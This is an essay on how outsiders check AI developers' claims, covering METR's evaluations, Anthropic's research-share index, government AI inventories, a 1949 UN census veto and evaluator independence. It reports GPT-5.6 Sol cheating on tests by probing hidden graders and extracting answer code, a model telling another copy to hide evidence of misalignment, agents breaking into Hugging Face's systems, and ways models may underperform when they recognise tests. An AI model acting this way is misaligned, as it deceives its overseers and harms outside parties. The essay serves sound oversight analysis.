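METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

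| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

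An invented example shows why the treatment of cheating matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of 16 hours each. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. The odds of success are 4 to 6 if cheating counts as failure, 4 to 2 if the evaluator leaves out those four attempts, and 8 to 2 if cheating counts as success. If each doubling of the task length divides the odds by 1.5, the formula gives time horizons of 8, 52 and 171 hours, respectively.

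A few long tasks can have this much influence because METR's suite contains so few of them. The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks. Earlier models were easier to measure. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, well within the suite's range, with an interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

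Counting cheating as failure seems right when a declaration states the least a model can do, because the model then gets credit only for work it did as asked. This rule may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Finding a bug in a test environment is also a skill, and it matters a great deal if the declaration concerns hacking. A checker should choose the scoring rule before the test and also publish the results under the alternative rules, as METR did. It could then close the loopholes and run the long tasks again. Repeating the tests with clearer instructions would also be useful, because METR thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat.

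Although its own measurement proved too uncertain to rely on, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It also judged that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" risk level for AI self-improvement. It based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

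### Who may publish the result

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The same terms applied to METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says that both sides informally understood that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and that it did not change any conclusion because of the review.

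OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. Under such terms, a reader of a favourable report can't know whether OpenAI would have allowed an unfavourable one. Before the test starts, a checker can reduce this problem by insisting on the right to say that the developer has removed something.

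METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have weighed that evidence differently, but outsiders can't see it, so they have to trust METR's judgement as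 well as its honesty.

An earlier METR review shows what a developer that wants an outsider to test its reasoning can hand over. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report with a section on automated research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version with five passages that were missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. The review mostly tested documents, and Anthropic had produced or selected much of what METR read.

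### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic declared that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of several that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far it thought current AI automates it. Epoch AI called the list a first attempt and asked readers to report mistakes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI does nothing at level 0 and works without any human at level 5. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general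 instruction while a person supervises.

Anthropic used its own models to apply the scale to internal records, including workplace chat messages on Slack. By this measure, the share of work with Claude at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

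Anthropic holds the records, chose the method and trained the rater. That doesn't make the figure false. If the method stayed the same, a rise from under 1% to 26% would be hard to explain by rating errors alone, but the exact level could easily be wrong. Written records may show in detail what an AI agent did but omit the conversation in which two researchers decided what it should do. A model might also overrate the contribution of another copy of itself.

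A checker would first ask what the 26% is a share of, because the company could truthfully declare a share of tasks or a share of hours, and the two can differ widely. Suppose AI leads 26 of a company's 100 tasks. If those 26 take an hour each and the other 74 take ten hours each, AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours.

The next step would be to have people rate the same work. If outsiders drew 400 records at random from the complete set and judged that Claude led the work in 26% of them, the sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way. They should rate the records without seeing the model's ratings, so the two results are independent. The test would be inexpensive and would show whether the human and AI raters agreed, but it would not reveal work that had left no record.

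METR's October assessment concerned the acceleration of research, not the share of it that Claude leads. If Claude led 26% of researchers' hours and did that work instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, people have to supervise the work Claude leads, and Claude also helps with the rest, so the actual speedup could be lower or higher. A finding about acceleration therefore can't confirm the 26% on its own, and outsiders need the underlying ratings to check the index.

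Anthropic published two other figures with the index that raise similar questions. During one week in July, it used about 6% of its research computing for safety work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company considers this figure conservative, because it counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. The counting rule is clear, but the company chose the week, which may not represent the year. Anthropic also declared that its monitor blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August, or more than 21,000. The rate alone can't show whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed things.

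Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor metrics such as these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators could test the index properly if they can choose the records and repeat the ratings, but they would mostly confirm the arithmetic if they can only watch Anthropic's staff calculate it.

### When a model recognises the test

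Soldiers usually know when an inspector is watching, and AI models increasingly produce reasoning that identifies a task as a test. METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models while the models believe nobody is watching.

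A model that recognises a test may follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, which makes its behaviour look better than it is. It may also do worse than it could on a test of ability. Underperformance is the greater danger when checking a declared capability, because a poor score would look like proof that the model is harmless.

The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that they deliberately fail them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to get higher scores. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task. If he is right, a current model is unlikely to be hiding its abilities as part of a plan. It could still underperform for other reasons, such as caution learned in safety training.

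The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its developer did not intend. METR drew some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had caught it. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result could then come from either a well-behaved model or one that hides its misbehaviour. METR says a traditional test before release can't tell the two apart, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

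An evaluator can look for underperformance in several ways. It can compare test results with records of the model's ordinary work, where much better performance would be suspicious. It can read the chain of thought for signs that the model held back. It can also briefly train a copy of the model on solved examples. If a handful of examples produces a very large improvement, the model probably had the ability already.

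All of these depend on the developer, which owns the records and the raw reasoning and can retrain the model. The chain of thought is also weaker evidence if the developer trains the model to keep certain thoughts out of it, because the model may then learn to hide its intentions. METR counted OpenAI's decision not to do this among the company's good safety practices.

### Inventories of government AI

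Evaluators can test only the models they know about. A capability inventory is a declared list of AI systems and what they can do, meant to show evaluators which systems exist. The US government has tried to compile such lists for its own agencies, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, has checked them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and three reported none. Only five of the twenty gave comprehensive information on every use they listed, while the other fifteen submitted incomplete or inaccurate data.

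GAO found this by comparing the inventories with the government's instructions for compiling them and by interviewing officials. Some agencies had left out required details, such as whether a system was already running. According to GAO's full report, the status of 346 uses, more than a quarter of the total, was unknown. Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) also mentions duplicate entries. Two inventories contained systems that the agencies later decided were not AI, which is understandable because definitions varied within the government.

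GAO compared the agencies' entries with the instructions, which could reveal empty fields but not missing systems. The five agencies with comprehensive information had described every system they listed, but the comparison could not show that they had listed every system they used. The fifteen others may have named every system even if they were careless about details. An agency that reported no AI had no entries to compare.

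GAO has a legal right to agencies' records but can't order an agency to correct its inventory, so it recommended that the fifteen agencies correct theirs. The report made 35 recommendations in all, to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed, several agreed only in part or took no position, and one rejected its recommendation. GAO can keep a recommendation publicly open until it is satisfied. When the Department of Homeland Security sent its 2023 inventory as proof of compliance, GAO found that gaps remained and left the recommendation open.

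GAO published its updates on these civilian recommendations in 2024. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that eleven agencies' inventories grew from a combined 571 AI uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Agencies were certainly adopting more AI, but some of the growth may have come from better reporting, and the totals don't show how much.

The Defense Department's list had a more serious problem, because nobody could estimate how many AI activities it left out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the inventory that the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center gave Congress in April 2021. It contained 685 budget accounts with AI-related activities, about five times the 135 that the department had reported in its information technology budget, but it excluded all classified activities and those paid for from operations and maintenance funds.

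The centre's own officials had told Congress that the list was incomplete. They explained that they had not yet converted all the relevant budget documents into searchable form, and that AI is hard to track because it is usually part of another system. GAO surveyed 39 organisations across the department and found no consistent definition of AI or method of reporting it.

An admitted gap is much better than a false claim of completeness, because a checker then knows which categories to ask about. But the public could not judge how well the centre had searched the categories it did cover, because the department considered the method sensitive and GAO had to leave the details out of the public version of its report.

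By April 2026 GAO had marked six of its seven recommendations to the department as implemented. One of the six called for a plan to complete the inventory, and GAO closed it after the department gave the White House budget office a roadmap with milestones and dates. The roadmap is evidence that a plan exists, but GAO's decision does not certify that the inventory is complete. The seventh recommendation, about who in the department is responsible for what, is still open.

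The 685 entries are also budget accounts, so they show where the department spends money on AI but reveal very little about what the systems can do. A checker with a complete list would still have to test the listed systems.

### What a success or a failure proves

When a model completes a difficult task in a fair test, the result sets a lower bound on what that version of the model can do with those tools and that amount of help. The evaluator has to rule out cheating and make sure that the answer was not in the training data. A later failure under worse conditions would not invalidate the result.

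A model's failure on a test proves much less than a success. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while a user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one. Thirty failures in a row would give the evaluator 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 10%. This bound applies only to the set-up tested, and a better harness could soon raise the rate.

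Outside tests are much better at confirming that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. If a developer tells investors that its model can do a week's programming unaided, an evaluator can ask for a demonstration. But an evaluator can't prove a developer's claim to a regulator that the model is unable to help make a weapon, however many attempts to get such help fail.

A claim that a model cannot do a task is more believable when the model falls far short of it. A model that regularly fails at one-hour tasks, even with its safeguards removed and several evaluators trying different methods, is very unlikely to manage 100-hour tasks. Repeated failure at a dangerous task is much less reassuring if the model can complete half of the steps. The developer should then declare the inability with the date, the version tested and the test set-up, and the checker should repeat the test whenever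 better tools appear.

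## What a checker can do when the figures do not agree

Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model, below the European threshold, but a checking body calculates 1.6 × 10²⁵ from a cloud company's rental records. The checker can't stop the model, but it can put increasing pressure on the developer to explain the difference.

| Step | What gives it force | How the reporting party can defeat it |
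|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | A deadline, and a rule on what silence means | Answer vaguely, or send far too many documents |
| Repeat the check | A right to choose a new sample or method | Tidy the records in the meantime, or refuse a second visit |
| Record the disagreement | A file that the party can't edit | Insist that reports contain only agreed facts |
| Publish | A right to publish without the party's consent | Withhold permission, or remove the evidence |
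| Refer | Another body that has the power to act | Win over that body, or hold a veto in it |

The checker should ask for an itemised total in its first letter without revealing its own estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵. This does no harm to an honest developer, and it prevents a dishonest one from inventing a missing item of exactly the right size. The developer may reply that it rented the chips for two models, and the checker can then ask for the other model's records.

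A checker can set a deadline for explaining a discrepancy and treat a failure to answer as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 discrepancies this large come from false declarations, and that 90% of honest developers answer within 30 days but only 40% of dishonest ones do. Eight honest developers and twelve dishonest ones then miss the deadline, so a missed deadline raises the chance of a false declaration from 20% to 60%, which is a good reason to investigate further but not proof that the declaration is false.

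A second check is most useful when it uses different evidence. If a test wrongly flags one honest declaration in ten, two such tests with unrelated errors will both flag only one in a hundred. But if the checker misreads a rental contract, a second check based on the same misreading will repeat the error.

The reporting party may also try to close the matter by announcing that it has fixed the problem, but this is another declaration until someone repeats the test. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to examine its internal system for monitoring AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had since repaired all those affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws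 in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

If the two sides still disagree, the checker should record both figures, the methods and dates behind them, the party's answer in its own words, and whatever the party refused to show. This record may have no effect for years. But if a former employee later supplies a third figure, the checker can see which of the first two it supports, and the party can't claim to have given a different explanation at the time.

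Publication lets customers, investors and other governments react, some of whom have power the checker lacks. In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. CNA reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose those removals, though they expected more openness in future.

The effect of a referral depends on the body that receives the report. A state that sits on that body may be able to protect itself. In 1949 the Soviet Union used such a position to stop a check from starting.

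### The census that the Soviet Union vetoed

In November 1948 the UN General Assembly asked for a plan for an international body to receive, check and publish full information on member states' troops and conventional (non-nuclear) weapons. The Commission for Conventional Armaments, which worked under the Security Council, adopted a French working paper on the subject in August 1949.

France's role was partly tactical. Nash, the deputy US delegate to the commission, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that American diplomats had already given their allies a paper setting out the US position. The British suggested that France introduce a proposal, because France and Belgium had been behind the Assembly's original request. The Americans thought this might be desirable, and also considered working through a subcommittee so that the plan would not carry any one country's name.

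The Assembly had asked for an organ that could check and publish but could not order a state to disband a regiment. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, still objected. New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Disarmament Proposal* reported his complaint that the plan would reveal information about Soviet forces but nothing about atomic weapons. He proposed a census that included those weapons.

At the UN Security Council's *451st Meeting* (1949), the French delegate, Jean Chauvel, replied that the Assembly had given atomic energy to a separate commission. He objected more strongly to an earlier Soviet proposal because it did not require anyone to verify the figures before the reductions began. He argued that disarmament would favour the dishonest if some declarations were false.

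Four days later the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, said that the new Soviet draft had no verification procedure either. He rejected the charge of espionage, saying that every state would supply the same information and accept the same inspections. Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, answered that without a commitment to reduce armaments, the information would help only intelligence services. The council then voted, as the record of the UN Security Council's *452nd Meeting* (1949) shows.

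| Draft resolution, 18 October 1949 | For | Against | Abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French plan for a census and verification | 9 | 2 | 0 | Soviet veto |
| Soviet census, including atomic weapons | 3 | 1 | 7 | Too few votes |
| Second French draft | 8 | 2 | 1 | Soviet veto |
| French motion to send the plan and the debates to the General Assembly | 9 | 0 | 2 | Council adopted it |

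The Soviet veto stopped the council from approving the check, but the dispute still went to the General Assembly. Malik had suggested before the voting that the council simply send the documents there, and he abstained when France proposed this. *Prohibition of the Atomic Weapon and Reduction by One-Third of the Armaments* (United Nations, 1949) records that the Assembly received the plan along with the records of the debates. The Assembly later approved the plan by 44 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, but this did not get inspectors into Soviet barracks.

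The Americans then lost interest in anything less than the full plan. The US State Department's *Regulation of Conventional Armaments* advised the US delegation not to support drafting an agreement unless the Soviet attitude changed, and to oppose a census without verification as futile. This seems too strict. The Warsaw Pact published figures in 1989 without inspections, and NATO could still compare them with its own.

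The Soviet complaint about espionage had some basis. CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* examined a later plan that included atomic weapons. It predicted that the Soviet Union would both join the plan and carry it out in bad faith, but noted that the early stages could probably be arranged so that the United States learned more than it gave away. The agency wanted inspectors to record numbers, types and sizes without studying technical details, and wanted the census to leave out manufacturing processes and details of new weapons. American officials therefore also wanted to limit what a checker could see, much as AI developers now want to protect the design of their models.

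The proposed organ would have worked within the Security Council's framework. If it had found 200,000 undeclared Soviet soldiers, its report might have gone to the council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any penalty. A referral has force only if the party being examined has no vote on the result.

### What the European Commission can enforce

No AI developer has a vote on the European Commission. If the documents it requests from a provider aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can use access through an API or access to the source code.

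Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with worldwide annual turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of that turnover for larger companies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

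Whether the fine deters a false declaration depends on the chance of detection. Suppose the company would gain €100 million by avoiding the duties that come with the threshold. With a 10% chance of getting caught and paying the maximum of €600 million, its expected fine is €60 million, so cheating would still pay. At 20%, the expected fine is €120 million, which is more than the gain. Lost customers and lawsuits would add to the cost, but the Commission may also fine less than the maximum. The power to punish therefore depends heavily on the evidence checkers can gather.

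The Commission can go further and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can therefore keep the model off the European market, but the provider can still finish training it and use it elsewhere.

A panel of independent scientists has a much weaker role under the Act. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It could send one about the discrepancy between 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from the provider. The Commission decides whether to do anything, so the panel has to persuade just one authority, and that authority has the legal power to act.

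### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

No comparable authority backs the American arrangement of September 2026. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a document that President Trump presented at the White House. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, and the document signalled no government regulation for now.

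The accord left open who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get and whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Each company has agreed separate terms on these points with its evaluators, and the terms differ a good deal.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort and OpenAI's devices | Public summary only; OpenAI could remove information, and the evaluators could not disclose the removals |
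| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of employees | No company veto; removals only in narrow categories, which METR can discuss |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | OpenAI may request removals, and Apollo can explain their effect |

Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, including customer data, information covered by lawyer-client privilege and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

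These terms are much better for a checker than those of METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which let the company redact any non-public information. They don't apply to every outsider, though. Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. When Anthropic says that outsiders have examined a model, it helps to know which tier they belonged to.

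OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes these terms, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who promised in September to match Anthropic's plan for employee-level access.

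Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against one employee's mistake or grudge. It could also let OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report, if nobody can prove the account another way and OpenAI accepts that its refusal may be published.

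One claim Apollo will test is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A search of four months can't prove this, although a single incident would refute it. The report will be more useful if Apollo says how many records it searched and how it chose them.

None of these contracts gives the evaluator the power to punish. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A company that misled its customers might still have to answer to the FTC.

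### Who pays the checker and who chooses it

An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid findings that would end the contract. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025 that included a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

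Payment for the evaluation is less of a concern for readers if the fee is fixed in advance and the checker controls publication. Other business between the checker and the company is a harder problem, because the company could reduce it after a bad report without touching the evaluation contract. Nobody has shown that Accenture softened a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

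METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. Anthropic has discussed pilots with other nonprofits that would also use their own money. Even without a fee, an evaluator still depends on AI companies if its reputation rests on access to their best models, because a company can withdraw that access. Donations may also be too small to fund the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and that the problem is partly money.

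The companies also choose their evaluators, so they can pick the one least likely to report a problem. If five qualified organisations had a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance of reporting a given problem, choosing one at random would give a 70% chance of a report, but a company that knew their habits could reduce it to 50%. Companies don't always choose the mildest critic. OpenAI picked METR for its November agreements after METR had helped expose the scale of a serious security failure at OpenAI.

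Anthropic has compared METR's position with that of the inspectors whom regulators keep permanently in the largest banks. METR's access resembles theirs more than its authority does, because a bank can't dismiss its inspectors, and they don't need an invitation to return the next year. AI companies could move closer to that model by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators. They would probably resist most over confidential information. Reuters reported earlier in October that companies already worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to rivals.

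### The dismissals at OpenAI

A checker inside a company depends on staff who will talk to it. OpenAI raised doubts about whether its staff would when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate an attack that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

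Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

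OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account of why the three safety researchers were fired. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express printed the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

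Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers' accounts are first-hand, but the researchers have an interest in the outcome. Both sides could also be partly right, since a company may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against employees who annoy it.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Balesni said publicly that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If fear halved each person's chance of reporting in the earlier whistleblower example, the chance that at least one of the 50 people would report would fall from 64% to about 40%.

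The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not formally do so, since it included METR in the agreements it signed six weeks later. To protect future contacts, a checker and the company could agree in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may share and through which channel. Employees who followed the rules could then prove it, and a company with a real complaint could point to the rule that someone broke. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, which is a good start if the company also puts the exceptions in writing.

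### Whether the checker should be able to block

The main argument for giving a checker a veto is that, without one, the party being checked can ignore its findings. SIGAR reported serious weaknesses in the Afghan rolls but could not stop any payments. GAO can keep a recommendation open for years but cannot make an agency act on it. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators had to rely on the company to report its own repairs.

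AI adds a problem of timing, because a training run may finish before a regulator responds. If the checker allows 30 days for an explanation, needs 60 to repeat the check and waits another 60 for the regulator, the process takes 150 days. Most large training runs finish in 60 to 120. A state that has recruited too many soldiers can still send them home, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

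Supporters of a weaker checker reply that parties grant access more easily to a checker that can't stop them. The history of troop limits partly supports this. The Western demand for agreed numbers before any treaty helped deadlock the Vienna talks for years, whereas 29 states accepted inspections under CFE-1A, which said that receiving a figure did not mean accepting it. The comparison is imperfect because the Cold War had ended by 1992 and the states had less to hide from each other. Anthropic's terms for METR also fit the argument, but nobody knows whether the company would have refused the same access to an evaluator with a veto.

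The 1949 vote is evidence against this reply. The Soviet Union rejected a census by a body that would have had no power over its army, saying it objected to what others would learn. A party that fears disclosure gains little from a promise that the checker can't block anything. The worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals is also a fear of disclosure, so AI companies may care more about sealed rooms, company laptops and limits on technical detail than about whether the checker has a veto.

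A second argument for doing without a veto is that a checker that approves a false figure shares the blame for it and has a reason to defend the mistake. METR avoids some of this by telling readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. A checker with the power to block may also not use it. The US command in Kabul could cut the Afghan ministries' funding, yet for a year it accepted every police total they sent.

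A checker without a veto can also speak on weaker evidence. Suppose that publishing a justified doubt is worth 5 points and publishing a mistaken one costs 1, while a justified block is worth 20 and a mistaken one costs 20. If p is the chance that the declaration is false, acting is worthwhile when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost.

The checker should then publish its doubt once p exceeds 17%, but block only above 50%. The points are invented, and a large enough danger would lower the threshold for blocking. Being able to publish is useful between 17% and 50%, where a checker that could only approve or forbid would have to stay silent.

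The case for a veto is strongest when nobody could reverse a model's release. For most other discrepancies, the checker seems better off leaving the decision to someone else, who should have to reply to its alert. If the Commission had to answer each alert from its scientific panel in public within 30 days, it could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to give its reasons.

A temporary hold, like the 42-day wait before a state could raise its limit under CFE-1A, would be another compromise. A developer with an unexplained discrepancy would have to postpone a release for 42 days, after which the hold would lapse unless a regulator extended it. This would give the checker time to repeat the test and the developer a good reason to answer the first letter quickly.
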